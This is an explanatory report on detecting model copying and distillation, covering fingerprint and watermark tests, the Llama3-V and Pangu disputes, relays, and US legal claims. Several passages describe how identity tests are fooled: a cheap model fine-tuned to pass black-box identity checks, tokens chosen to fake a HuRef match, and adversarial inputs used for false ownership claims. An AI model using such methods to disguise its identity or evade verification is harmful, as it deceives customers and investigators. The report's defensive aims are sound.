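The same problem makes some accuracy figures look better than they are. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), HuRef and REEF identified the base of all 48 modified models, while two planted-fingerprint schemes produced their secret answers only 52% and 58% of the time. But every suspect's true base was among the six candidate families, so HuRef and REEF only had to pick the closest family, which is easier than deciding whether a suspect is related to any of them.

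### Why distillation is harder to show

The high detection rates above are all for models that contain some of the original's weights, but a distilled student normally contains none of its teacher's weights. If the student's maker started from a public model, comparing weights will identify that public model and give no information about the teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore call distillation "invisible" to weight comparison.

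Huang and colleagues trained 64 students on the answers of four teachers and tried seven existing fingerprinting methods on them, including HuRef and REEF. None did noticeably better than guessing. Their own black-box test, DistillTrace, assumes that a student's answers are unusually predictable to its teacher. For each of 200 questions, the developer's model calculates a probability p for every token of the suspect model's answer. The test converts each p into log(p / (1 − p)), averages the results, and subtracts the average score of four unrelated models' answers to the same question, because answers to easy questions are predictable to any model. A statistical test then checks whether the differences are mostly positive.

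Given one distilled and one unrelated model, DistillTrace scored the distilled one higher about 85% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 33% of the distilled models. This fell to 12% when the suspect ran with different system prompts and to 10% when its host changed how the model sampled words. The tester also needs questions similar to those the copier used. A negative result is therefore very weak evidence of innocence, although the test costs only about $0.57 per suspect.

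A positive result can also have innocent causes. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) trained a classifier to tell public collections of web text apart, and found that it could also identify which collection a model had learned from using the model's output. Two companies that train on the same collection may therefore have models that produce similar text, even if neither copied the other. The companies may also have bought data from the same vendor or distilled the same third model with permission. DistillTrace's unrelated models correct for this only if they share those sources.

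### Asking a model who made it

A popular test for distillation is to ask the suspected model who made it. If a Chinese or European model replies that it is Claude, the reply does not by itself prove distillation, because a model has no record of its own origin. It produces this reply like any other, from patterns in its training data and any instructions its host has placed before the question.

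The public web contains many chatbot answers that people have pasted into forums, articles and datasets, including many in which the chatbot gives its name. A company that trains on web pages collects these answers too. In its data, a famous rival chatbot's name may follow questions about an AI's identity far more often than the name of the company's own model does, especially if that model is new. The model can then give the rival's name even though the company never sent the rival a request.

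Suppose 30% of models distilled from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, and 10% of other models do so because of web text. Seeing a model call itself Claude then triples the odds that it was distilled from Claude. If the odds were 1 to 20 before the test, they become 3 to 20, or a probability of 13%. A screenshot is even weaker evidence, because it does not show how many times someone asked before getting that reply.

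A model giving the right name is even weaker evidence, because a distiller can replace the teacher's name throughout the harvested answers with one command, and a host can set any name in the system prompt. The reply would be good evidence only if it contained something not found on the web, such as an unpublished code name, which would then act as a kind of canary.

### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

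In the best-documented case without a planted mark, an unusual skill exposed the copy. On May 29, 2024, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, two Stanford undergraduates, and Mustafa Aljadery, who had studied at the University of Southern California, announced Llama3-V, a model that handles images and text. According to TMTPost's *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model*, they claimed that it performed as well as models such as GPT-4V and cost only $500 to pre-train.

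Internet users soon noticed how much Llama3-V resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The two had the same structure and configuration file, according to Yicai's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*. That suggested copying but did not prove that Llama3-V contained MiniCPM's weights, because anyone can reuse a published design. Both teams had built on Meta's Llama 3, so the models' language weights would probably have matched closely even if neither team had copied the other.

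The bamboo slip results were much harder to explain without copying. The Tsinghua team had trained MiniCPM to read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, Chinese texts written on bamboo strips between 475 and 221 BC. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of ModelBest, said the team had scanned and annotated the slips itself and never published the data. On June 2, ModelBest confirmed that Llama3-V could read them too. Liu added that "even the error examples are the same" for the two models.

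The shared errors are stronger evidence than the shared skill. Two models may agree on a character because both read it correctly, but there are many ways to misread it. Some ancient characters look alike, so suppose two unrelated models that misread the same character would choose the same wrong reading a third of the time. The chance that they would agree on ten such errors is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. The unpublished data served as an unintentional canary. Distilling MiniCPM's readings of the slips could have passed on the same mistakes, but direct copying is more likely because the configuration file was identical and anyone could download the weights.

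On the same day that ModelBest confirmed the skill, Garg and Sharma admitted that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's, according to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. A day later they apologized to MiniCPM's authors and said that they had taken their own model down. They said Aljadery had written the code and had not responded when they asked for proof that it was original. China Daily reported that by then Aljadery's X account was private and the accompanying website was gone. The bamboo slips had shown where the model came from, but the only public account of who copied it came from two of its three named authors.

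## Avoiding a false accusation

The dispute over Llama3-V ended quickly because two of its makers admitted the resemblance and withdrew the model. Other accused companies have denied copying, and a denial may be true. A positive test can result from chance, an innocent relationship between two models, a service that secretly forwards requests to the original, or a dishonest accuser.

### What a positive result means

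Chang and colleagues' decoy-key test for watermarks detected 45% of students at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when the watermark used three preceding tokens. If a developer ran the test on 10,000 models, 1,000 of which were students of its own model, it would flag about 450 students and 9 innocent models, so about 98% of the flagged models would be students. If only 10 of the 10,000 were students, it would flag four or five of them and about ten innocent models, so only about 31% of the flagged models would be students.

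The general formula is

P = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of suspects that are students, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate.

| Share of suspects that are students | Chance that a flagged model is a student | Chance that an unflagged model is a student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 98% | 5.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 0.55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% | 0.055% |

The developer has to estimate π from other evidence. One in ten might be reasonable for a shortlist of companies that its API logs already connect to harvesting, and one in a thousand for a sweep of every model it can reach. The last column also shows that a negative result lowers the probability that a shortlisted company copied the model only from 10% to 5.8%.

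The false-positive rate is also uncertain because it varies from one watermark key to another. If the developer's key has a true rate of 1%, the 98% in the table falls to 83% and the 31% to 4%. Chang and colleagues trained 50 control students on the same teacher's answers without a watermark, and the test flagged none of them. This is good evidence that the test reacts to the watermark and not to the teacher's style, but 50 controls are far too few to confirm a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

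A second piece of evidence can make up for a low starting probability. If a model with a 31% chance of being a student also fails another test with the same error rates, the chance rises to 99.5%. As with signals in API traffic, this holds only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. A record of the suspect's accounts harvesting answers would be independent of the first test, unlike more questions under the same key.

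### Testing many models, keys and statistics

A developer that tests 500 innocent models at a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a 39% chance of flagging at least one. The risk also grows when it runs many tests on one model. For example, a developer that changed its watermark key every month for a year and looks for each of the 12 keys in five subjects runs 60 tests. If the tests are independent, an innocent model has about a 6% chance of failing at least one.

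The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 0.1%, each of the 60 tests would need a p-value below about 1 in 60,000. With the decoy-key method, that takes about 60,000 keys and, at the rate Chang and colleagues reported, about 27,000 hours on a data-center graphics chip. It takes less computation to treat the first round only as a source of leads, then test each flagged model once more under a different key that the developer was also using for customers at the time.

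A search can also hide inside a single comparison. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, look for the ordering of one model's units that best lines up with another model's. They then calculate a limit on the p-value:

p ≤ n! × exp(−c²/2)

Here n is the number of units, n! is the number of ways to order them, and c measures how well the best ordering fits. One experiment used a small Qwen model with 896 units that had been given a new vocabulary and trained further. Early in that training, c was 94.5. For a single ordering chosen in advance, the chance of such a good fit would be about 10⁻¹⁹³⁹. But this ordering was the best of about 10²²⁵⁸ possible ones, so the corrected limit on that chance is above 1 and the result is no evidence.

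Because of the correction, the test at first missed that the two models were related. It detected the relationship after more training, when the p-value fell to 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. Without the correction, though, picking the best of so many orderings would make unrelated models look related too.

If an analyst tries twenty statistics and publishes only the most striking one, readers cannot correct for the selection because they don't know about the other nineteen. The analyst should choose the statistic before looking at the suspect model, or report every statistic tried.

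### Innocent relations between models

Models can write alike because they share public training data. Zhang and Goldstein cite a 2025 finding by Jiang and colleagues that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts. A test can account for this by including control models that share the suspect's training data. *TokenPrint* (2026) calibrated a test on 32 open models from nine developer families and also compared models that different organizations had trained on the same text collection. If such pairs score as high as the suspect paired with the accuser's model, the suspect's score may reflect only shared data.

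Weights are less likely to mislead in this way. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two random seeds and two datasets, and only models with the same seed matched, even though their data differed. A match could therefore have another innocent explanation, since two developers could in principle start from identical weights if they used the same public training code with the same default seed and model dimensions. An investigator who finds a match between models of identical design should ask both developers for their seeds.

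A common ancestor is a more frequent problem. Two companies that separately fine-tune the same Llama model will produce models with almost identical weights. The investigator can therefore subtract the ancestor's weights from both models and compare only the changes. If the changes also match, the models share more than their Llama ancestor. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the raw weights of models with a common ancestor typically have a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more, while the changes made by separate training runs are almost unrelated.

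Their tool for decomposing merged models faces a similar problem, because adding a second candidate parent always improves the fit slightly, even if that model is unrelated to the suspect. For an ordinary fine-tuned model, an irrelevant second parent removes about 25% of the remaining mismatch. For a real merge that was later fine-tuned, the second parent removes about 40%. The tool therefore reports a merge only when the second parent removes at least 30%, which leaves a fairly narrow margin on each side.

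Tracing a model to the family whose answers are most similar can also lead an investigator to the wrong company. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared models by how often they gave each possible one-token answer. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5 is a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

### The Pangu dispute

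On June 30, 2025, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the model's weights. On July 4, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper to GitHub alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied the allegation the next day, The Star reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025).

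The evidence in Yoon, Chun and colleagues' *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) was a simple statistic. Each layer of a language model has four tables of attention weights, which control how the model draws on earlier words. Yoon and colleagues measured the standard deviation of each table, or how widely its numbers are spread, which gave four curves per model with one value per layer. They rescaled the curves to the same average and spread, then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves, where 1 means they have exactly the same shape.

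The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Among twelve models from several families, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had converted Qwen from an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and trained it further. As a check, they looked at a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly made this way, and its curves resembled its parent's.

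The accusers also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to a TMTPost article by zhangxinyue (2025). The notice shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which is separate from the model's weights. Open-source licenses commonly allow this and require the notice to stay in place. Huawei said it had followed the licenses and marked the open-source parts, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. It also said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips rather than continuing to train another company's model.

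The correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it appears. It reduces billions of weights to four curves of a few dozen points each, and smooth curves easily correlate. Two models with values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, 20, 30, 50 would have a correlation of 0.98, although they share only an upward trend. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so the Pangu result was only slightly above that range. Twelve models are also too few to show how often unrelated pairs exceed 0.9.

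Later tests of the statistic have given conflicting results. Zhang and Goldstein found that it detected 99.2% of related models on the LeaFBench benchmark at a 1% false-positive rate, better than HuRef or REEF. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that the statistic "saturates at high values" even for independently trained models, while two methods that compare weights directly stay near zero.

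Both findings could be true. The statistic can separate related from unrelated models on a benchmark as long as the related ones score higher, even if they score 0.99 and the unrelated ones 0.9. In that case, the right threshold would be well above the 0.7 that made Pangu look exceptional, and a score of 0.927 might fall below it, in the range of unrelated models.

The dispute was never clearly resolved. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives. The accusers were never clearly identified; zhangxinyue reports that the poster claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers. But rerunning them would have confirmed only the arithmetic, and the disagreement was about what the number meant. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu Pro MoE under "models of unclear origin"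 in the February 2026 version of their paper.

Anyone could download Qwen2.5-14B, so even proof that Huawei's model descended from it would have shown that Huawei gave a false account of its training, not that it stole weights. Comparing the weights directly, with a method that also handles converted models, would give much better evidence than the curves.

### Composer 2 and permission

The technical suspicion about Cursor's Composer 2 was correct. BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that Moonshot's tokenizer team examined the model in March 2026 and found that its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, was identical to Kimi's. The team concluded that Composer 2 was a further-trained Kimi model and publicly questioned whether Cursor had complied with the license and paid.

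An identical tokenizer is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can reuse a published one. But Cursor confirmed that its model was built on Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base. That share may affect how much credit Cursor deserves, but it doesn't change the model's origin.

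Whether Cursor had complied with the license was a more complicated question. BestHub reports that Kimi K2.5's license requires commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. It argues that Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation clearly put it over the threshold, but a valuation measures neither users nor revenue. More importantly, Cursor could have had permission outside the public license. The statement that Willison reproduced describes an authorized partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models.

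If BestHub's account is right, employees of the model's developer publicly questioned a use that their company had authorized. A large developer may grant rights through hosts, cloud platforms and resellers, and its engineers may not know about all the agreements. Before accusing anyone, it should check its contracts with those intermediaries and with its direct customers. Whether an authorized user should have credited the model is a separate question.

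### A relay or a student

A service may answer like Claude because it is sending its customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days in 2026, while its customers believed they were using Kimi. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with selected customers, those whose requests showed signs of coding tools such as Claude Code.

A relay like this would mislead almost every black-box test. Someone testing "Kimi" would be testing Claude, and might conclude that Moonshot had stolen Claude's weights or distilled it extremely well. Two honest testers could also disagree if DeepSeek relayed only requests from customers with coding tools, because one using Claude Code could receive Claude's answers while the other, sending plain API requests, received DeepSeek's.

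If the suspect's weights are public, the best way to rule out a relay is to run them on a computer with no outside connection. If the model is available only through an API, the developer can send the service a question containing an invented sentence, then search the developer's own logs for that sentence. If the sentence arrives before the service replies, the service is probably forwarding requests.

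The timing matters because some companies run saved conversations through another company's model later. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi answered customers with its own MiMo models, then ran the saved conversations through Claude to produce training data. In that case, the sentence would also reach Anthropic, but only after the customer had received MiMo's answer.

| Check | Relay | Student |
|---|---|---|
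| Send an invented sentence and search the developer's logs | It arrives before the service replies | It does not arrive, or arrives after the reply |
| Run the ordinary watermark test on a short answer | Often clearly positive | Usually negative |
| Compare the frequencies of one-token answers | About as close as two samples from one model | Usually less close |
| Block the accounts that carry the requests | The answers change at once | The answers stay the same |
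| Run downloadable weights offline | The resemblance disappears | The resemblance remains |

*One Token Is Enough* provides figures for the third check. The researchers measured the distance between models' answer frequencies, which is zero if the frequencies are identical. Two samples from the same model had a median distance of 0.140. Cogito v2.1, which its makers trained from a DeepSeek V3 base, was 0.268 to 0.308 from the three closest DeepSeek models. A distance near 0.14 therefore suggests the service is running the original model, while one near 0.3 suggests a related model. However, Cogito inherited DeepSeek's weights, and a student model trained only on the original's output text might be further away.

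This test is not accurate enough to support an accusation. When its threshold is set so that the two error rates are equal, it rejects 7.3% of true matches and accepts the same share of false ones. It also cannot show why a service is running a particular model. In the study, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was at a distance of 0.141 from a Qwen3 model, about as close as two samples of the same model. Qwen3's weights are public, so that result does not show unauthorized use.

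None of the checks can both confirm and rule out a relay. A relay that goes through a cloud platform or a second reseller may not appear in the logs the developer can search, and a service could reword each request before forwarding it. A company may also both run a relay and train a student. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek both saved relayed exchanges for training. Finding a relay therefore does not clear the company's own models, which the developer has to test separately.

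### False claims by the accuser

The checks so far assume an honest accuser. Liu, Zhang and colleagues studied dishonest accusers in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), using image classifiers. In the procedure they examined, an accuser gives a judge a set of test pictures with unusual labels. The judge runs the suspect model on the pictures and rules that the model is a copy if it gives enough of those labels.

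A dishonest accuser can choose pictures that fool most models in the same way. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and a change designed for one model often fools others. The accuser can therefore prepare the pictures on its own models and use them to accuse a competitor that copied nothing. Liu and colleagues tried this on five well-known ownership tests, and in realistic configurations the false claims succeeded against every model they tried, including the one behind Amazon's Rekognition service.

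A timestamp doesn't prevent this attack. An accuser who must register its pictures before the suspect's model exists can't tailor them to that model, but pictures that fool almost any model will probably fool future ones too.

The judge's threshold also matters. Suppose innocent models give the accuser's labels for 8% of the pictures on average and 12% at most, while known copies give them for 84% on average and 70% at least. A threshold at the highest innocent score, 12%, would catch nearly every copy but could condemn an innocent model that scores 13%. A threshold of 70% would protect innocent models but let a thief avoid detection by slightly altering a copy. The midpoint between the two averages is 46%, and Liu and colleagues consider this kind of compromise the most sensible in practice. They say the judge should set one threshold for all claims before receiving any, using models and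 test pictures that the judge made.

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) showed that tests based on natural fingerprints have a related weakness. These tests measure how similarly two models respond, so a dishonest accuser can submit unusually easy pictures that every competent model labels correctly and with high confidence. On a set of dog pictures tested with a method called ModelDiff, this reduced the average distance between innocent models and the accuser's from 0.131 to 0.093. The innocent models were then closer to the accuser's model than real copies, whose average distance was 0.108. With another method, Zest, innocent models moved closer but stayed 20% to 36% further away than real copies, so a strict threshold might still have cleared them.

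Their defense requires a model's responses to form a particular signature, a list of values, each −1 or 1. The owner makes small changes to the test pictures until their own model produces the signature, and the judge checks whether the suspect model produces it too. Easy pictures no longer help a dishonest accuser, because a model can agree with the accuser's on every label without producing the signature. If an unrelated model's values were like independent coin tosses, they would match a 40-value signature about once in a trillion tests. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the defense blocked every false claim, raised no false alarms on independent models and identified all the real copies.

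The owner must not be able to choose the signature after seeing how other models respond, or they could search for one that another model happens to match. Shao and colleagues have the owner register the fingerprint with a third party that later runs the test, though they note that the law does not yet properly provide for this role. Their experiments used far simpler models than modern chatbots.

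Language models are open to similar manipulation. HuRef, a method for comparing weights, calculates its fingerprint for a chosen set of tokens. *SELF* (2025) showed that certain tokens make the fingerprint of Qwen1.5-7B closely resemble that of the unrelated Llama-2-7B, without any change to either model. A judge can prevent this by choosing the tokens or using a method whose result depends only on the weights. Chain & Hash addresses the same problem for planted fingerprints by using a hash function to choose the secret answers.

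### Imitated fingerprints

A model's maker can also imitate another model's fingerprint. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) consider a seller that advertises an expensive model but runs a cheap one. They found that inexpensive fine-tuning can make the cheap model pass common black-box identity tests while remaining useful for ordinary requests. It could also adapt when testers changed their methods.

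This works because a customer can afford only a limited number of questions and usually judges the answers with a simple classifier, so the cheap model needs to imitate the expensive one only on the kinds of questions the test uses. Zhang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case with a single table of weights, that light fine-tuning cannot make a smaller model match a larger one on every input. A broad enough test should therefore expose an imitation.

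A match on a few well-known identity questions does not prove that the suspect model contains the original's weights or learned its main skills. It may have learned only how the original answers such questions. Someone could even teach a model those answers to make it look like an unauthorized copy. The tester should keep the questions secret, cover many subjects and check whether the models also share rare errors. Testing the weights is better still, because teaching a model to answer like another does not reproduce the other model's weights.

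### A testing protocol

No standard procedure for these investigations exists yet, but the safeguards above fit together in a workable order.

1. **Fix the test in advance.** The developer writes down the suspects, questions, keys, statistic, threshold and number of attempts. It then publishes a cryptographic hash of the document with a date. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but anyone who later receives the document can check that the developer hasn't changed it.

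2. **Choose innocent controls.** These should include models that share the suspect's size, ancestor and public training data, as well as unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir use OpenLLaMA, for example, which has the same design as Llama but started from different weights. The developer also needs some known copies to measure the detection rate.

3. **Give the test to someone independent.** The tester should not know which model is the suspect or which key is real. The decoy-key test makes this practical because it needs only answers written under each key, not the keys themselves. The developer can supply 1,000 unlabeled sets of answers, with the identity of the true set in a sealed file, and open the file after the tester has ranked them. To stop the developer from treating the true set differently, the tester should choose the questions and observe how the developer produces the answers.

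4. **Rule out a relay and a license.** The developer searches its logs for the test questions, repeats the test through different accounts and tools, and asks its hosts and resellers about any agreements. An authorized use may explain the whole result.

5. **Report the limits of the result.** Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake their tool can make. It shows each score next to the scores of unrelated models and says only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model. If it cannot calculate one of its measures, it fills in the average for unrelated pairs, so that a gap in the data does not count as evidence of copying. A report on distillation should also give the number of tests, including the negative ones.

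6. **Let the accused reply before publication.** The accused company needs enough detail to repeat the test, and enough time to do so. It may have evidence that no outsider can obtain, such as invoices for training data or an agreement with a reseller. If the dispute is about weights, it can offer saved versions from the start of training, which would show whether the model began as random numbers or as someone else's model. The independent tester can examine these in confidence, so the company does not have to hand its weights to the competitor accusing it.

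## What the evidence is worth in court

A test result that passes all these checks establishes only a fact about two models, and the developer must still use it to support a legal claim. The United States has no statute that creates special rights in AI systems or their output, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), so the claim must rest on general law.

As of early December 2026, no court in the United States, China or Europe appears to have ruled on the distillation of a language model, and none of the US developers that accused Chinese companies of it appears to have sued them. In May, Tishler (2026) knew of no published decision directly on point (*Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*). According to Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else’s Work*, Anthropic's accusations, including one against Alibaba, alleged breaches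 of its terms of service but nothing "definitively illegal".

| Claim | What the developer must prove | Evidence that helps most | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | It owns original expression, and the defendant copied it | Canary or planted fingerprint | Whether the law protects what was copied |
| Breach of terms | The defendant accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss | Account records, plus a canary or watermark in the student | Whether the student's maker accepted the terms; the size of the loss |
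| Trade secrets | The defendant acquired or used valuable secret information improperly | Access logs and decoys for files; a canary in hidden reasoning | Whether ordinary answers contain a secret |
| Computer misuse | The defendant got past a limit on access | Records of bans and evasion; alarm credentials | Who controlled the accounts |
| Fraud | The defendant knowingly deceived the developer to obtain something of value | Sign-up and payment records | Whether the student's maker or a reseller lied |

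### Copyright and planted errors

Rural Telephone Service, a telephone company in Kansas, put fictitious listings in its directory to catch copiers. Four of them appeared in a directory from Feist Publications, along with 1,305 of Rural's real ones. Feist had clearly copied, but the US Supreme Court ruled in its favor in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). Copyright does not protect facts, and it requires at least a little creativity, which the Court did not find in an alphabetical list of names and numbers. The work Rural had put into collecting the listings did not entitle it to copyright.

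In *Nester's Map v. Hagstrom* (1992), a federal court held that copyright did not protect the invented streets in a guide for New York taxi drivers. The publisher had argued that the streets were fiction. The court reasoned that the law must treat false facts as facts if a publisher presents them as true, because otherwise nobody could copy real facts without the risk of copying a false one. By the same reasoning, a developer could not claim copyright in the melting point of its fictitious mineral.

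A developer has an even weaker claim to its model's ordinary answers. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that an AI system cannot be an author under US law, and that its output is protected only if a human contributed enough to it. Even when an answer qualifies, the provider usually transfers ownership to the user, according to *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026). Anthropic would therefore have no copyright claim even if a canary or watermark proved beyond doubt that a student model had learned from Claude's answers.

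Whether copyright protects weights is less settled. People choose the training data and write the training program, but the program sets their values. A developer whose weights were copied would have a safer claim to any code copied with them.

### Breach of terms

Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, tried to use a contract to protect text whose copyright it did not own. In some lyrics, it mixed straight and curly apostrophes in a pattern that spelled "REDHANDED" in Morse code. The pattern appeared in lyrics that Google displayed above its search results. Genius sued Google and one of its suppliers, LyricFind, for breaking its terms of service and for unfair competition.

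A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2020, and the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2022. At that stage the courts had to assume that Genius's account of the copying was true. Genius lost because it had used state-law claims to try to stop the reproduction of text. Copyright law governs that, and the federal Copyright Act overrides such claims.

A developer could answer that its terms forbid training a rival model, not copying text. Courts might accept that, but they disagree about how far the Copyright Act overrides contracts. In 2024, a federal judge in California relied partly on the Act to dismiss X's claims against Bright Data, a company that scrapes websites. *Fastcase v. Alexi*, filed in November 2025 (Proskauer, 2025), may clarify how courts interpret license terms that restrict AI training, though it concerns a database of legal material.

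Even if the terms are valid, the developer must connect the right defendant to them. According to Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*, it would have to prove who acted, through which account, with what intent and with what measurable harm. If a reseller's proxy network opened the accounts, the reseller accepted the terms, and the laboratory that trained on the answers can say it never did. A canary sent only to those accounts could connect them to the student model, but it would not make the laboratory a party to the contract.

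The laboratory might also admit using the answers but deny training on them, which Tishler calls the validation defense. A company that compares its model's answers with a rival's also sends many structured queries and stores the replies, so validation and training look alike from outside. When Elon Musk testified in *Musk v. Altman* that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, he added that it was "standard practice" to "use other AIs to validate your AI". A canary is good evidence against this defense, because a model does not learn an invented fact when a company only stores the answer on a benchmarking dashboard.

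Harm is harder to show. The distiller usually paid for the answers it trained on, directly or through a reseller, so the developer has to prove a further loss. Customers who chose the student might otherwise have chosen a third company's model, and a fingerprint can't show what they would have done. The developer could instead ask for an injunction, a court order to stop using or selling the student.

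Jenkins says European law might treat terms like Anthropic's as unfair, but the EU directive on unfair terms protects consumers, and a company running thousands of accounts to train a model would have trouble presenting itself as one. The accused have a better argument under competition law. The terms forbid customers to build competing products, and Jenkins argues that such restrictions deserve closer scrutiny if the provider has significant market power.

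### Trade secrets

US law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Weights on a guarded server easily qualify. Someone who takes them by breaking in or bribing an employee has used improper means.

Distillation is harder to fit into this definition. Sokhansanj argues that ordinary answers are not secret, because anyone with an account can get them. The accused can also claim reverse engineering, which the US statute expressly allows. A competitor may buy a product, study how it works and build its own. Jenkins notes that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive also allows reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products, unless a contract forbids it. But the US statute counts misrepresentation as an improper means, so a distiller that used false names would be in a weaker position than one that signed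 up openly.

The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million life-insurance quotes in four days from a public website. Doing this by hand would have taken "thousands of man-hours". No single quote was secret, but the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many could still be misappropriation. Compulife had in effect allowed the public to collect as many quotes as a human could, and the bot collected far more. The court sent the case back for new findings, and in 2024 it upheld a trade-secret judgment for Compulife.

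Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this ruling to distillation. Sokhansanj thinks it marks the outer limit of trade-secret law, because the case involved a proprietary database and allegedly copied software. For ordinary answers, Sokhansanj's reading seems stronger. The quotes came directly from Compulife's database, so a large enough collection of them reproduced part of the secret. Sixteen million answers from Claude do not reproduce its weights, so Anthropic would have to name another secret that they contain.

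Claude's hidden reasoning is the best candidate for a trade secret claim. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could get full nonpublic reasoning, but saw no evidence that they could. In October, Anthropic described distillers obtaining it. The encryption and checks Anthropic uses to hide the reasoning would help it show that it took reasonable measures to keep the reasoning secret. To prove what was taken, a developer could plant a canary only in the hidden reasoning. If a student model reproduced the canary, it would have learned from something the developer never meant to release.

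The developer must also show that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that the secret was obtained improperly. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* raises the problem of showing that one stolen file contributed to one ability of a model when even the model's makers cannot explain how its abilities arise. Slightly altered copies of internal documents would help. If a rival's training code contained a setting that appeared only in one altered copy of a training recipe, the developer could show use without explaining how the model's abilities arose.

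Knowledge is also a problem when someone builds on a copied model. Tishler describes a start-up that builds a product on an open model, unaware that the model's maker distilled it from a rival. The product may inherit the watermark or canary, and the test would point to a company that did nothing improper. A letter with the test results might give the start-up reason to know of the distillation from that date on.

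### Computer misuse and fraud

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what is authorized. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to access certain information does not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer with a valid account who trains a model on the provider's answers has therefore probably broken only a contract.

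The legal position changes when the developer closes an account and the customer returns under another name. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network address. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the company had acted without authorization. Sokhansanj also cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the defendants used other people's credentials to get protected records from a public state website. A distiller using stolen API keys would be in much the same position.

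For this claim, the developer needs records of each ban, any warning letter and the accounts that replaced the banned ones. It does not need to show that anyone trained a model. A company suing under the Act must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and it can count the cost of its investigation to reach that amount. The proxy network again complicates the claim, because the person who evaded the ban may work for the reseller.

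Fraud requires a knowingly false statement on which the developer relied. False names and locations fit this definition well, especially since Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A prosecutor could also charge wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that such a scheme can be criminal even if the deceiver doesn't mean to cause the victim a financial loss, so it may not matter that the distiller paid for access. A court would still have to decide whether a model's answers are property.

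### Logs in the prosecution of Linwei Ding

In the best-documented US prosecution over stolen AI technology, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took documents about the chips and software in the data centers where Google trains its models. The case involved neither weights nor fingerprints. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), starting in May 2022 Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This helped Ding avoid immediate detection.

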